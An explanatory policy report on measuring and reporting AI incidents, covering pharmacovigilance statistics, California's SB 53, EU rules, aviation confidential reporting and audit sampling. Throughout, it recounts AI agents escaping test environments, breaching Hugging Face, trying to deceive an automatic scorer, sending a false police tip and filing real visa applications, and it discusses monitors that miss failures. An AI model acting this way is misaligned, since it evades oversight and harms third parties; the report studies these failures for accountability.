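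A new survey could improve on this by asking a random sample of adults whether an AI system had harmed them in the past year and whom they had told. Surveys can already reach the relevant users. Mengesha and colleagues cite an October 2025 survey in which 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. But a survey can only measure harms that people have noticed and connected with AI.

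To find harms that users do not notice, researchers would need a random sample of conversations from all the main chatbots. Company figures are too incomplete to replace such a sample. For example, by May 2026 Google had not published the share of Gemini users who have conversations about suicide or self-harm.

For very common harms, such a sample would make the database count unnecessary. If there were 4 million bad responses about self-harm in 2025 and AIID had six individual cases, it recorded about one in 670,000. Reviewers would need to find about that many bad responses to expect one to match an entry. They could estimate the total much more easily by multiplying the rate of bad responses in the sample by the number of conversations. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data for harms that are too private or widespread for individual incident reports.

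Estimating unrecorded failures inside companies would require a different sample. Leading AI developers are few enough that reviewers could include all of them and draw a random sample of test runs, internal deployments and security alerts from each. Participation would have to be compulsory, or at least universal, because companies that volunteer may be more open than those that refuse. The reviewers would use a fixed procedure to look for failures, then check how many already had a database entry.

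Developers would have to check whether their incidents are in the database before publishing anything about them. AIID had no entry for Anthropic's three break-ins when the company's staff found them in July 2026, but it had all three within weeks of the announcement. The measured inclusion rate would therefore have risen from zero in July to 100% in late August.

Three cases are also far too few to estimate the inclusion rate. Even with none of the three recorded, the true rate could be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. If reviewers found 300 internal failures and none had an entry, they could be confident that the rate was below 1%. That would mean at least 100 such failures for every one recorded, but the sample would set no upper limit on that ratio.

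## Can developers be compared when usage and reporting rates are unknown?

Drug regulators have long worked with data that have the same main defects as AI incident counts. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send them reports of suspected side effects, but the reports don't show how many people took each drug or how many side effects went unreported. Regulators therefore treat the reports as leads to investigate, not as rates. One of their standard statistics, the reporting odds ratio, cancels out differences in use. Applied to AI incidents, it could show that a certain kind of failure at one developer deserves a closer look, but it cannot rank developers by safety.

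### How regulators use voluntary reports

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for side effects and checked how many had reached the reporting system. In the median study, 94% had gone unreported. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, so reporting rates ranged from 2% to 18%. If two equally harmful and equally popular drugs had reporting rates of 2% and 18%, the second would have nine times as many reports. The studies differed in method and setting, so reporting rates may differ less between drugs than between these studies.

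Serious harm can go unreported too. In general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all side effects and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, the median rate for more serious side effects was 95%.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns people who search its public database that the reports cannot be used to estimate how often a side effect occurs. A report does not establish that the product caused the event, and the data by themselves "are not an indicator of the safety profile of a product". FDA still screens the reports regularly and publishes potential signals of serious risks.

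A signal is information that suggests a new causal link and is strong enough to justify checking. According to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024), reviewers follow up a signal by checking whether the drug's official information already lists the side effect, then reading the individual reports for other explanations, such as the patient's illness or another drug. The statistics only help them decide which reports to read first.

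### The reporting odds ratio

A database of side effects has no records of people who took a drug and came to no harm. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) explains that analysts instead use the reports on other drugs as a baseline to check whether a side effect makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports.

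The same calculation would work for AI developers. Suppose a database holds 500 entries, 100 of them about developer X:

| | Self-harm | All other harms |
|---|---|---|
| Developer X | 30 | 70 |
| All other developers | 60 | 340 |

The reporting odds ratio divides X's odds of self-harm to other harms by the other developers' odds:

**(30 / 70) / (60 / 340) = (30 × 340) / (70 × 60) ≈ 2.4**

A ratio of 1 would mean that self-harm is as prominent among X's entries as among everyone else's. To allow for chance, *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), a study of drugs linked to muscle breakdown, uses the standard 95% confidence interval:

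**exp[ln(2.43) ± 1.96 × √(1/30 + 1/70 + 1/60 + 1/340)] ≈ 1.5 to 4.0**

Under a common rule, a ratio counts as a signal if it is based on at least three reports and the lower limit of its interval is above 1, so X's self-harm entries would qualify. The muscle-breakdown study also required more than 100 reports of the side effect for each drug, and few AI developers have that many entries of any kind. In the 2025 ranking of chatbots, ChatGPT had 35 entries and its three main rivals had 11 each. If 3 of a rival's 11 entries and 5 of ChatGPT's 35 concerned self-harm, the ratio would be 2.25, but its interval would run from about 0.4 to 11, so it would not count as a signal.

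Testing many combinations also produces false signals. An analyst who compared 20 developers on 10 kinds of harm would run 200 tests. Even if the developers did not differ, about five tests would have a lower limit above 1 by chance, assuming large enough counts.

### What the ratio cancels and what it leaves in

The expected number of entries is exposure × harm rate × inclusion probability. X's exposure affects its self-harm entries and its other entries equally, so it disappears when one is divided by the other. What remains is:

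**ratio = (relative harm rate of self-harm at X / the same at other developers) × (relative inclusion probability of self-harm at X / the same at other developers)**

"Relative" here means compared with other harms at the same developer or developers. The next table shows how changing one factor at a time affects the ratio.

| Change | X: self-harm, other | Other developers: self-harm, other | Ratio |
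|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30, 70 | 60, 340 | 2.4 |
| Remove doubled scrutiny of everything X does | 15, 35 | 60, 340 | 2.4 |
| Remove doubled scrutiny of X's self-harm cases alone | 15, 70 | 60, 340 | 1.2 |
| X halves its other failures | 30, 35 | 60, 340 | 4.9 |
| Other developers gain 100 self-harm entries | 30, 70 | 160, 340 | 0.9 |

If closer attention from reporters and editors doubles X's entries of every kind, the ratio stays at 2.4. This is the method's main advantage over a raw count. But if closer attention doubles only X's self-harm entries, correcting for it halves the ratio to 1.2, with an interval from about 0.65 to 2.3, which is no longer a signal.

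X can also look worse after making its products safer. If it halves its other failures, self-harm makes up a larger share of those that remain, and the ratio doubles to 4.9. A developer whose products are ten times as dangerous as its rivals' in every respect would still have a ratio of 1, because the ratio describes only the mix of a developer's recorded failures and not their overall frequency.

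The last row shows that X's ratio also depends on its competitors' entries. If a scandal at a competitor adds 100 self-harm entries, the signal for X disappears even though nothing at X has changed, an effect pharmacologists call masking.

For these reasons, Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using such ratios to compare drugs. A fair comparison would require equal overall reporting rates and no difference in which side effects people report. Studies that checked the ratios against measured risks found only weak to moderate correlations, even for well-understood side effects.

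### Lawsuits and famous cases

Attention often focuses on one product and one kind of harm. Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports caused by publicity, a regulator's warning or a lawsuit rather than by an increase in harm. FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* lists publicity and how long a product has been on the market among the factors that influence whether anyone reports an event.

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*. They searched 20.7 million FDA reports for drugs linked to osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue, outside the jaw. Tenofovir disoproxil, an antiviral drug that was the subject of mass litigation over bone and kidney injury, had a reporting odds ratio of 157.9, but lawyers had submitted 84.5% of its osteonecrosis cases. The ratio fell to 6.3 when the researchers counted only reports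 from health professionals. It was 6.2 in Canada's database and 10.5 in Japan's, which contain fewer reports solicited by lawyers. Litigation therefore probably inflated the American ratio many times over, although some link between the drug and the disease remained.

The litigation also distorted the results for other drugs. Qi and colleagues included 34 drugs with no plausible connection to osteonecrosis. Their ratios should have been close to 1, but the median was 0.16 because a few heavily reported drugs had raised the baseline. Removing those drugs raised the other estimates about 2.35-fold.

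Self-harm linked to chatbots is likely to attract stimulated reporting. After one family sues, other families may search a relative's chat history, lawyers may look for more clients, and journalists may follow up cases they would otherwise have missed. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, a study of antidepressants in children and adolescents, warns that people may report suicidality more readily than less conspicuous side effects. If the first lawsuit names developer X, X's self-harm entries will probably rise faster than its other entries or its rivals' self-harm entries. No published study appears to have measured this effect in an AI incident database.

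The extra cases can be genuine. A lawsuit may reveal deaths that nobody had connected with a chatbot, making the record for X more complete. The comparison becomes unfair because nobody has searched as hard for similar deaths among users of other chatbots. Publicity about one product can also increase reports about similar ones. After the cholesterol drug cerivastatin was withdrawn, reports of muscle breakdown increased for other drugs in its class. A lawsuit against one chatbot's maker could likewise raise the counts for all chatbots, which would make X's ratio too low instead of too high.

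An analyst could recalculate the ratio without the entries that became public only through litigation, much as Qi and colleagues did with reports from health professionals. If the ratio stayed high, publicity would be a less likely explanation. But AIID and AIM hold so few distinct self-harm cases that this might leave almost none. Cutroneo and colleagues add that recent studies have found publicity to matter less for drug signals than researchers once thought, so an analyst should check for its effect in each case rather than assume it.

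### Differences in what people use a product for

Even if reporting rates were identical, a developer's mix of entries would depend on who uses its products and why. People with diabetes already have a higher risk of pancreatitis, so a diabetes drug can have many pancreatitis reports without causing pancreatitis. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication.

Suppose X makes a companion chatbot and a rival makes one mostly for office work. Both chatbots respond badly in 1 in 100 conversations about suicidal thoughts. If such conversations make up 3 in every 1,000 for X's chatbot but 1 in 1,000 for the rival's, X's will have three times as many bad responses per conversation, even though its safeguards are equally good.

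One remedy is to compare products that serve the same purpose. Voxelotor treats sickle-cell disease, which can itself cause osteonecrosis. When Qi and colleagues compared it only with other drugs for sickle-cell disease, its ratio was 0.97, so the disease seems to explain the reports. X would be compared with other companion chatbots.

A narrow baseline can also hide a real problem. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of a cancer drug that damages the heart. Compared with all drugs, it produces a signal, but compared with other cancer drugs it may not, because many of them damage the heart too. Similarly, if every companion chatbot handled self-harm badly, X would look normal compared with the others.

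Adjusting for use can also hide harm for which a developer is partly responsible. A doctor decides which patients receive a drug, but an AI company can decide to market a chatbot to lonely teenagers. If it does so without suitable safeguards, the resulting harm is partly due to its own practice, and an analysis restricted to companion chatbots would leave out the effect of that decision.

### Has anyone applied the method to AI incidents?

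No published study appears to have calculated a reporting odds ratio from AI incidents. Abraham and colleagues corrected AIID data to estimate trends over time, not differences between developers.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a related method to find groups that a system harms disproportionately. It compares a group's share of the reports with its known share of the people who used the system. On real data about vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, the method found groups already known to suffer more harm. The researchers explicitly exclude accident catalogues such as AIID, which collect unrelated large events, because their method needs many individual reports about one system.

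Their reasoning is still useful because it replaces the assumption of equal reporting with a limit on how unequal reporting can be. If a group is over-represented by a factor of 1.75, and its ratio of reports to harmful events is at most 1.25 times the average, its true risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. Similarly, a developer with 20% of chatbot use and 35% of the entries would have a harm rate at least 1.4 times the average, provided that its failures were at most 1.25 times as likely as average to be recorded. Both the share of use and the limit of 1.25 would need evidence from outside the database.

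### Bounds that assume nothing about missing events

An analyst who has no evidence about the missing events can still calculate the most extreme values they allow. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. Suppose that 20% of recorded incidents followed a skipped safety test and that the records cover 10% of all events. The true share is:

**0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × (share among unrecorded events)**

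The true share is 2% if none of the unrecorded events followed a skipped test, and 92% if all of them did. The records rule out only values outside that range. The range is 90 percentage points wide because 90% of events are missing, so collecting more entries does not narrow it unless coverage also improves.

The real range would be even wider, because AIID has no core field for what a developer did before an incident. If 20% of entries showed that a test was skipped, 30% showed that it was completed and 50% had no information about it, the upper limit would rise to 97%. The 10% coverage is also an assumption.

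Comparing two developers is even harder. Suppose a skipped test preceded 40% of X's recorded incidents and 10% of Y's, and the database records the same share of each developer's incidents. X's true rate of skipped tests across all incidents, recorded or not, is certain to be higher than Y's only if the database records more than about 77% of them. If it records 10%, the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 94% for X and from 1% to 91% for Y.

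Further assumptions narrow the range, but they need justification. In the first example, if the share among unrecorded events were between half and double the recorded 20%, the true share would be between 11% and 38%. The recorded share could be too high if reporters find skipped tests newsworthy, or too low if companies that skip tests also overlook more of their failures.

Even knowing the exact share of incidents that followed a skipped test would not show that skipping it is dangerous. Suppose developers skipped the test before 20% of comparable releases. If the test made no difference, we would expect 20% of incidents to involve releases that skipped it.

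### How large a bias would erase a difference?

Sensitivity analysis starts from an observed difference and calculates how much bias would explain it. Suppose X has 30 entries and Y has 10. The table shows the ratio of their true harm rates under different assumptions.

| | Failures equally likely to be recorded | X's twice as likely | X's three times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal use | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
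| X has twice the use | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

With equal use, the gap would disappear if X's incidents were three times as likely to be included as Y's. If X has twice the use, they would only need to be 1.5 times as likely, and any larger difference would mean that Y has more incidents per use. The observed ratio of 3 is also uncertain because of chance, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 6.1.

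Whether a bias of that size is plausible depends on the harm. A threefold difference in disclosure rates between two developers is easy to believe for internal failures, where disclosure depends on the company, but not for deaths in self-driving cars. If each company's fatal crashes had between an 80% and a 100% chance of being recorded, differences in recording could inflate the ratio of their crash rates by a factor of at most 1.25. A company with three times as many recorded fatal crashes per mile as another would then have a true rate at least 2.4 times as high, apart from chance.

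The same kind of check works on the reporting odds ratio. Developer X's self-harm signal would disappear if 9 of its 30 self-harm entries existed only because of extra attention, since the lower limit would then fall below 1. Qi and colleagues similarly tested whether unrecorded steroid use could explain their results for drugs. Reclassifying about 10% of mycophenolate's 43 cases without recorded steroid use was enough to remove its signal, while removing imiglucerase's signal required reclassifying 94% of its 117 such cases. Both drugs had met the same criteria for a signal, but the imiglucerase result is much harder to dismiss.

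*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, February 2026) proposes using Manski's bounds and a measure called the E-value on data such as AIID's to study whether failures are more likely to cause harm when a system acts with less human oversight. Its numerical examples concern a 2012 trading failure and an invented loan business. The paper does not apply the proposed methods to any incidents and leaves all estimation from incident data to future work. That work would need more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 from systems with low automation, and the number of deployments the incidents came from.

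The E-value measures how strong an unmeasured common cause, or confounder, would have to be to explain an association. For an observed risk ratio RR, it is:

**E = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)]**

If harm were twice as common with highly automated systems, the E-value would be 2 + √2, or about 3.4. To account for the whole association, a confounder such as a company's willingness to take risks would have to make both high automation and harm at least 3.4 times as likely. Selective recording alone would produce a ratio of 2 if harm from highly automated systems were only twice as likely to enter the database. An analyst who used the E-value to test for selection bias would therefore think the result more secure than it is.

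## Which kinds of reporting would capture what the press misses?

Developers with logs, engineers who stopped a test, outside evaluators, and users whose chatbots went wrong often know about failures the press misses, or could find them. Governments can require developers to report, an independent body can collect confidential reports, outsiders can search for failures, and users and workers can report what they see. Each approach would fill gaps in AIID and AIM, but would also have its own selection bias.

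| Source | What it can reveal | Who can read the results | New bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports | Failures that the developer has detected and that meet the legal definition | Regulators; the public may see only totals | Developers that look harder report more |
| Confidential voluntary reports | Near misses and mistakes that nobody has to report | The body that collects them; the public may see anonymised versions | People report more when they trust the system or fear a penalty |
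| Active surveillance by outsiders | Failures that nobody has noticed | The evaluators and the developer, unless a law or contract provides for publication | The search misses whatever the evaluators cannot access |
| User and worker reports | Harm in everyday use, and warnings that managers ignored | Depends on who receives them | People who notice AI failures and feel safe reporting them are over-represented |

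### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

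The EU AI Act's reporting rules cover the most powerful general-purpose models (Article 55) and high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants (Article 73).

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
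| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU Article 55 | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |
| EU Article 73 | Serious incidents | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

The dates for Article 73 reflect amendments from July 2026 that postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The EU defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition covers only harm that has happened, so it leaves out near misses.

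California's definition depends partly on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

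### Would the laws have covered the Hugging Face attack?

State officials said that the July 2026 attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The table compares the attack with the law's four triggers.

| Trigger in SB 53 | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, causes death or injury | No known injury |
| A catastrophic risk causes actual harm | An autonomous cyberattack is the right kind of conduct, but the known harm was far below the threshold |
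| Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there was no known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The last trigger is the only one that does not require actual harm. It excludes tests designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents were trying to learn how to deceive the automatic scorer. A lawyer could argue that a scorer is not one of the developer's controls because it only grades the work, or that the attack did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state's view is therefore reasonable, but this trigger leaves a lot open to interpretation, and the developer has to interpret it before anyone else sees the evidence.

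The narrow scope was deliberate. According to a California Assembly analysis, one amendment to the bill limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those "that actually result in harm". Pho reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, now says the governor made a mistake in rejecting his broader 2024 bill.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, says that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the attack. The notification does not show that EU law required it, since a company may report a doubtful case as a precaution. The brief also points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

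Even if SB 53 had covered the attack, the public would have learned nothing sooner. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role a day after discovering it, two weeks before a report to the state would have been due. A rule that also covered near misses could have made a much larger difference. OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission on 26 May. If that had been reportable, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 10 June, a month before the attack began. But staff would first have had to recognise the event as a near miss.

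### What California will publish from 2027

The statute requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" on the incidents it has reviewed, but does not explicitly require the office to publish the report. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025), however, reported that the office would begin "publishing annual reports" in 2027.

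The public will probably be able to read the office's report. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in a public register of agency reports, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date and has a field for a link. But individual incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must leave out from its report anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

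The yearly report may therefore show how many incidents the office reviewed but not which companies had them. AIID's editors could not create entries from such a total. The individual reports may also contain little about developer practice. The form has to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It doesn't have to describe earlier warnings, tests or safeguards.

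A low total would also be easy to misread. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If the state judges most of them as it judged the Hugging Face attack, the first report could list few incidents or none.

The law also lets the office accept a federal law or guidance document as a substitute if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent, even if it does not require reports to California. If the office did so, its count could fall because companies were reporting elsewhere.

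### Proposals to widen the rules

In August 2026, OpenAI called for SB 53 to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The monitoring would look for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. The word "could" might also cover near misses, but only those that threatened a third party. An agent that compromised only OpenAI's own servers would probably fall outside this definition.

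The GovAI brief recommends that reporting cover near misses and failures during training, evaluation and internal use, whoever they affect. It would also require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, specify what data developers must preserve, and make developers plan repairs that regulators check. An investigation with preserved logs could show what a developer did before the failure, which a simple count does not.

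*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from 10 November, supports SB 53's basic design, in which companies choose and disclose their safety practices and government bodies verify their claims. It says California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and that how officials sort incoming reports is an important design choice. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or California's Office of Emergency Services.

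In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for ways to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, which he released on 18 November, would expand reporting and shorten the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that imminent catastrophic risks would have a 24-hour deadline.

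The shorter deadline would probably matter less than the wider scope. A 48-hour deadline for reporting Anthropic's three break-ins would have expired on 26 July. The state would then have learned of them four days before the public did, but at least 12 weeks after the first one.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another Anthropic case with the same pattern. One of the company's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the two months before Anthropic detected the tip.

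The recommendations do not bind anyone until lawmakers act. In early December, CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reported that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that Newsom planned an order to help agencies prepare. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised "full incident reporting". In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in the country's rules.

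### Burden, flooding and defensive reporting

Business groups opposed even the present version of SB 53. One of them, the Chamber of Progress, argued that it would make developers spend time and resources on "hypothetical risks" instead of demonstrable harms, the Los Angeles Times reported. This objection is weak against the existing incident form, which requires only four pieces of information about severe and presumably rare events. It would be much stronger against a rule that covered near misses, because a company would have to investigate many events to decide which ones qualify.

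Too many trivial reports could also hide the important ones. If an automatic monitor had flagged 1% of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs, including the six that led to a breach, and the rules had required the company to report every alert, a regulator would have received about 1,410 reports, or 235 for each breach. Sidhu and colleagues point out that companies already need people to sort through large numbers of alerts, and that there is no standard method for classifying AI incidents.

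To keep the number of reports manageable, a regulator could require a full report only when an agent gets past a control and reaches something it should not, and accept monthly totals for blocked attempts. Developers would also need to report the number of test runs, so that a company does not look worse just because it tests more. Under California's self-driving car rules, companies report test mileage as well as collisions, but SB 53 does not require a comparable denominator for incidents.

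Defensive under-reporting is harder to prevent. A developer can interpret the definition narrowly, describe an event vaguely or avoid investigations that might uncover something reportable. Under SB 53, the reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that never searches its old logs may never have to report what is in them. A large developer that fails to report can be fined at most $1 million per violation. This is less than 0.2% of its yearly revenue, since the law defines a large developer as one with yearly revenue above $500 million.

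Lawsuits may be a bigger worry. KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. Hoefer warns that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as well as anyone trying to prevent the next failure. If such a report can decide a court case, the company's lawyers will probably want it to contain as little as possible.

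GovAI recommends testing safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early, candid reports. The protection would need limits, because broad immunity could let a careless company avoid responsibility by reporting an incident just before the evidence became public.

### How aviation protects people who report mistakes

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has offered limited protection of this kind since the 1970s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates flying and funds the system, but NASA runs it, so people can report their mistakes to an agency that cannot punish pilots or airlines. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others send roughly 100,000 reports a year.

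A report goes through several steps:

1. Someone involved in an event describes it to NASA.
2. Safety analysts read the report and may call the person for more detail.
3. NASA returns the part of the form with the person's name, which also serves as proof of when they filed it.
4. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can fix it.
5. NASA removes identifying details and adds a selection of the reports to a public database.

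The FAA may still learn of the mistake in another way, for example from radar records. If so, it generally will not fine the person or suspend their licence, as long as they broke the rule unintentionally, reported it within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

ASRS warns that its reports cannot be used to measure how common a problem is, because they are not a random sample. People differ in whether they know about the system and how willing they are to use it. If ASRS receives 800 reports of an error in a year, not counting duplicates, the error probably happened at least 800 times, but the true number could be 1,000 or 100,000. The legal protection probably adds another bias, because pilots have more reason to report errors that controllers are likely to have seen.

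A similar system for AI would be useful mainly for finding out how failures happen. An engineer could explain that an alert went off but nobody had the authority to stop the test, a detail the company might leave out of a formal report and a journalist might never learn.

### What works when there are only a few developers

Anonymity is much easier in aviation than in AI development because thousands of crews fly the same types of aircraft. A report of a wrong turn on a taxiway could come from almost any of them. Only a handful of companies build the most powerful AI models. If there are five, a reader with no other information has a one-in-five chance of guessing which one an anonymous report came from. If the report mentions a test method that only two of them use, the chance rises to one in two.

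Colleagues can identify a person even more easily. If a report says that agents took control of an internal server after an outage, colleagues might be able to identify the six engineers on call that night. Removing the engineers' names would not help much, and leaving out the outage, the server and the date would also remove much of what other developers could learn.

Several features of ASRS would still suit AI:

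- The recipient would have no power to punish the developer or the reporter.
- Employees could report directly, without their manager's approval.
- The legal protection would cover honest mistakes but not deliberate violations or serious harm.
- Staff could quickly warn other developers about an urgent fault without naming the source.

Publishing detailed accounts of individual events would suit the field less well. The recipient could instead wait to release lessons drawn from several reports, for example until at least three developers had reported similar failures. This rule would protect companies better, but in a field of five developers it would hold back lessons from failures that only one or two had reported.

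Confidentiality also conflicts with accountability, because the better a reporting system hides its sources, the less outsiders can use it to judge a particular developer. A confidential system could make AI safer without helping the public tell which companies are careful.

The US government began building a voluntary reporting channel in October 2026. According to Hoefer, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and compromises its operator's limits, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It also defines control near misses and provides ways to share both kinds of event with the three agencies.

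This definition fits internal failures much better than SB 53's. It would cover the Hugging Face attack, and probably the unauthorised internet access that OpenAI staff saw in May. It would also cover a 2026 case in which an Anthropic model, told to fill in a practice form, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live US government website. But it excludes actions that an attacker directs, so the reports would not be a complete record of security lapses. NIST, like NASA, has no power to punish the companies that report to it, but that may not reassure them unless the law also limits how courts and other agencies can use the reports.

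### Searching for failures instead of waiting for reports

Mandatory and confidential systems both depend on someone noticing a failure. Epidemiologists reduce this problem with sentinel sites, a fixed group of clinics that look for a disease in the same way every week. Each clinic knows how many patients it serves, applies the same definition of a case and, in some networks, sends samples to a laboratory. If sites with 500,000 registered patients find 250 cases of influenza in a week, the rate is 50 per 100,000, whether or not other clinics report their cases.

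A similar system could measure errors in AI products. Suppose 20 medical practices each checked 50 randomly chosen AI scribe notes every month against recordings of the appointments. If 12 of the 1,000 notes checked in a month contained a false statement, the error rate would be 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 2.1%. The figure would apply to other practices only if the 20 were reasonably typical, and practices that volunteer might be more careful than most.

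Sentinel sites work poorly for rare events. One in 23,500 of Anthropic's test runs led to a breach. A reviewer who read 1,000 random runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing a breach, and would have needed to read about 70,000 for a 95% chance. Evaluators therefore need software that searches all the logs and a way to check what the software misses.

Evaluators could review every run that a developer's monitor flags and a random sample of the runs it does not. Suppose the monitor flags 500 of 100,000 runs, and 50 of the 500 are real failures. Evaluators then read 2,000 of the other 99,500 runs and find one more failure. Scaling up gives about 50 missed failures, which would mean the monitor caught roughly half of the total. This estimate is very uncertain, because one failure in the sample is compatible with anything from 1 to 277 missed failures, but a larger sample would narrow the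 range. Unlike capture-recapture with news databases, this method can find failures that no one outside the company knew about.

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed evaluators within the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. These evaluators are the closest thing to a sentinel site inside a developer, but no results from them appear to be public yet. To carry out active surveillance, they would need access to training runs and internal deployments, a fixed search procedure, and the right to choose which logs they read.

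METR and Redwood Research had less freedom when they studied the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI chose the period they examined. Evaluators may also hesitate to publish embarrassing results if they want to be invited back. METR staff member Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, CalMatters reports.

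The November recommendations address this conflict of interest by having California license auditors and consider assigning them to developers, instead of letting developers hire their own. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that the auditors would assess models continuously and give regulators unredacted findings. Two laws Newsom signed in 2026 provide a partial basis for this. One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a public registry of AI auditors.

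Assigned auditors with full access would probably provide the best evidence on failures inside companies. But that evidence may not reach the public or the incident databases unless the rules require publication. The first audit reports could also make safety seem to worsen suddenly, because they would uncover failures that had gone unrecorded for years.

### Reports from workers and users

Workers can report problems that their company has noticed but not acted on. SB 53 protects employees who warn California's Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people within the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to whoever made the report.

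The protection applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees an agent break out of a test may not qualify, although other California whistleblower rules may apply. The November recommendations would extend the protection to contractors and former employees. From 2027 the Attorney General must summarize the reports each year, but the reports are exempt from the public records law. A worker's warning could therefore lead to an investigation without appearing in AIID.

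Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services through a confidential portal, described on its web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law requires the office to review developers' reports but only permits it to review the public's. Most people will have nothing that qualifies, because the threshold is as high for them as for developers. A patient with a false entry in a medical record, for example, would have to report it elsewhere.

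User reports matter most where no large developer controls or observes how people use a model. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a response to New York's new rules, argues for independent reporting that also covers open models and AI agents. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The original developer of such a model may have no logs of how others use it, so a reporting law or an embedded evaluator would reveal little.

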